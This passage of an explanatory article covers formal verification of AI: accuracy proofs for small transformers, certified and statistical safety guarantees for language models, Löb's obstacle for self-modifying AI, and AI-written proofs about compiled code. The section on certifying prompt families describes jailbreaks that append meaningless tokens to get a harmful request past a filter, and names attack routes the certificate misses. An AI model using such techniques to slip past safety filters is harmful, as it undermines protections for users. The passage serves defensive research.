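The simplest program runs the network on every input. This gives the exact accuracy, but it would be wholly impractical for a language model, because with 50,000 possible *tokens* (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁴⁷⁰⁰ prompts of 1,000 tokens.

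To find shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues worked out how the networks compute their answers, an approach called *mechanistic interpretability*. A network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, then copies what it attends to. Its other parts have almost no effect. The researchers used this explanation to design 102 proof strategies, which serve as templates here.

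One strategy checks only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. If the network is right on all such inputs that one can make from the numbers in a longer list, it is right on that list too. Other strategies save more computation by bounding parts of the network separately. These are some of the results, averaged over all 151 networks:

| Strategy | Operations | Accuracy proved |
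|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| At most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Bound parts separately, with a correction | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same without the correction | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Also simplify the path that bypasses attention, with a crude error bound | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

The last bound guarantees a correct answer on only about 57 inputs. The networks are the same in every row, so these differences come entirely from the proof strategy.

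Bounding parts of a network separately can lose accuracy. Suppose one part contributes y to a score and another contributes −y, where y can be anything from 0 to 10. The total is always 0. But the first part's lowest value is 0 and the second's is −10, so a proof that treats them separately can show only that the total is at least −10. The correction in the table moves the average effect of the shared variable from one part to the other before bounding them, which would recover the exact answer in this example.

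### The cost of what nobody can explain

A proof has to assume the worst about any part of the network that the explanation leaves out. In the small transformers, a product of several matrices determines the attention. One component of this product is about 620 times as strong as the next, so a proof can replace the whole product with that component and lose little.

If the proof simplifies the matrices before multiplying them, each simplification causes only a small error. But the proof must allow for the worst way these errors could combine, which makes the error bound orders of magnitude larger than the real error and the resulting bound on accuracy worthless. Similarly, 100 errors of size 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof that doesn't track the signs has to allow for a total of 1.

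Gross and colleagues suspect that larger networks will often have this problem, because there may be no short explanation of why small errors don't build up from layer to layer. They suggest that researchers might have to settle for estimates of the typical case. Such estimates could be much closer to the truth, but they would no longer be sound, so they could miss the unusual cases that an attacker looks for.

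The proofs also test the explanation. Among proofs of the same length, those for networks that matched the explanation more closely tended to give tighter bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for testing explanations.

In later work, Wilson Wu and colleagues (2024) studied networks that learn to combine rearrangements of five objects. Earlier explanations of such networks had not produced any useful bound, but theirs led to proofs that ran three times faster than checking every input and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks. A threefold speedup is still far too small for a language model.

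A developer can also replace the network with code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a program that extracts the algorithm from a network trained to add numbers and writes it in Python. The researchers then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. If a developer deploys the code instead of the network, the proof doesn't have to cover the network's unexplained parts. But the code also lacks anything useful that those parts did, and most of what a language model does has no definition as exact as that of addition.

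### Certifying a family of prompts

For large language models, researchers have instead certified behaviour over a stated family of prompts. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar et al., 2023) does this for attacks that append meaningless text to a harmful request to get it past a filter. The method removes the last token, the last two tokens and so on up to a limit d, and runs the filter on each version. If the attacker added at most d tokens, one of these versions is the original request, so a filter that recognises the original as harmful catches every attack in the family.

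This guarantee is exact and doesn't require understanding the filter's network. It doesn't cover attacks that rephrase the request, spread it over several messages or add more than d tokens, or requests that the filter would have missed anyway.

Other certificates are statistical. Researchers define a probability distribution over prompts, sample from it, have a judge label the model's answers and calculate a confidence interval for the failure rate. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary et al., 2025) uses sets of prompts that differ only in the group of people they mention, and adds random text or variations on known attacks before each prompt. The certificate bounds the probability that the model's answers show bias.

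This method works for a model of any size and always produces an interval, so it avoids failed searches. But the result depends on the choice of prompts and on the judge. It also bounds only an average, and an attacker can use the worst prompt in the family as often as they like. If 50 sampled prompts produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 6 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about 3 million samples without a failure.

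Certificates of danger are more informative. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Risks in Multi-turn Conversation with Large Language Models*, sampled conversations made up of related questions and found a lower bound on the rate of catastrophic answers as high as 70 per cent for the worst model. *Lumos* (2025) introduces a language for describing the distributions that such samples come from. In its tests, a model that interprets images gave unsafe driving advice at least 90 per cent of the time in scenarios where the car was turning right in the rain. A model that fails this often on one family of inputs is unsafe whatever it does elsewhere, but a low failure rate there would not show how it behaves in other kinds of conversation.

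### An AI that needs a proof before it changes itself

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber described a self-improving program called the *Gödel machine*. It starts with axioms about its hardware, its surroundings, its goal and its own code, and it searches for proofs while it works. It rewrites itself only when it has proved that switching now will achieve more than continuing to search, which might lead to an even better rewrite. It therefore never makes a change that it can't prove beneficial from its axioms, even if the change would be an improvement.

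*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) shows that this can exclude an ordinary improvement. Suppose an AI uses a proof system T, such as standard arithmetic with axioms about its surroundings, and takes an action only if T proves it safe. Suppose the action is building a faster successor that follows the same rule. The successor is safe if everything T proves is true. To approve it on these grounds, the AI has to prove in T that any action T proves safe is actually safe.

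*Löb's theorem* prevents this. If T proves "□φ implies φ", where □φ means "T proves φ", then T already proves φ. If T proved this implication for every statement φ, it would also prove that 0 = 1. The AI can therefore establish that the successor would be right about a particular action only if T already proves that action safe. But the point of building a successor is to let it handle situations that the AI hasn't examined.

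The theorem has a short proof. Suppose T proves "□φ implies φ".

1. By a standard construction, there is a sentence ψ that T proves equivalent to "□ψ implies φ".
2. If T proves ψ, it also proves □ψ, because it can check its own proofs. From these it can derive φ. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "□ψ implies □φ".
3. Combined with the assumption, this gives "□ψ implies φ".
4. That is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ, and therefore □ψ.
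5. By step 3, T proves φ.

The proof the AI needs doesn't exist in T, so a longer search wouldn't find it. A stronger system, such as T plus the axiom that everything T proves is true, can supply the proof. An AI that uses the stronger system can approve a successor that uses T, but that successor can't approve another successor that uses T. If the first AI starts with a fixed number of such axioms, each generation has one fewer than the last, until none are left.

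Researchers have proposed several ways round the obstacle:

- The successor submits a proof for each action to a fixed checker. The checker then has a proof of φ itself and doesn't need to trust the successor's reasoning in general. A gatekeeper works this way, but it has to stay in place permanently.
- The AI proves a simpler fact about the successor's design, such as that it has no way to switch off a safety valve. This makes no reference to the successor's proofs, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply.
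- The number of remaining levels of trust is left unspecified, so that each generation can use one fewer without anyone fixing where the countdown starts. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss a method of this kind.
- The AI uses probabilities instead of proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, describe an algorithm that learns to trust its own future beliefs, but the guarantees hold only in the long run.

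Simply letting the AI trust its successors can go wrong. Suppose it has to press a button at some point. It may reason that its successor will press the button, so it can wait. Every successor reasons the same way, and none of them ever presses the button.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove a related result. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume it is safe, and an AGI if it always matches or exceeds human ability. Under these definitions, no system can be all three at once.

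For example, suppose a program stops only if the AI says that the program never stops. Either answer from the AI would be false, so a safe AI has to stay silent, and the program runs forever. A person who assumes that the AI is safe can work out that the program never stops, but the AI can't say so. The result depends on a very strict definition of AGI, under which failing one such puzzle disqualifies a system that surpasses people at everything else.

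These theorems also have little bearing on current practice, because developers don't require a proof before they retrain a language model. They matter for proposals that would require a proof before every change. Löb's theorem also doesn't prevent people from approving the successor, since they can assume T. The proof would then depend on that assumption, much as Hoare's rules depend on the truths of arithmetic.

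### What cheap proofs change

AI systems can now write proofs on a scale that people never could. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that language models suit this work, however many mistakes they make, because a small, trusted program checks each proof and rejects the invalid ones.

Anthropic reported proofs about compiled code in October 2026. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), they run to about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 for each program of 18,000 machine instructions. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks.

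General-purpose AI systems greatly ease the limits from human labour and narrow templates. A general proof language such as Rocq, which Claude used, can express polynomials, unions of polyhedra, statements with "there exists" and much else, so an AI can change its approach when one kind of invariant fails. Some searches still fail, and Anthropic is publishing specifications that Claude couldn't prove. Löb's theorem still applies within a fixed system, however many proofs an AI writes, and a longer proof of a network's accuracy helps only if the computation remains feasible.

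The proofs also leave out some kinds of failure. They show that a program will not crash, make a memory error or fail one of its built-in checks on any input under 64 MB. They cover 239 entry points that people had already chosen for automated testing, on a modelled processor and operating system with a single thread. The model excludes faulty hardware and bugs that appear only when several threads run at once. A program can also satisfy the property and still return the wrong answer.

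A specification can sometimes be tested too. Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the programming language Python and proved that it follows a formal description of the language. To check the description, the researchers compared the interpreter with the standard version of Python on more than 1.7 million random programs. The results agreed in 99.95 per cent of cases, and the differences were known edge cases. Developers who want to specify harmless advice have no reference program to test their specification against.
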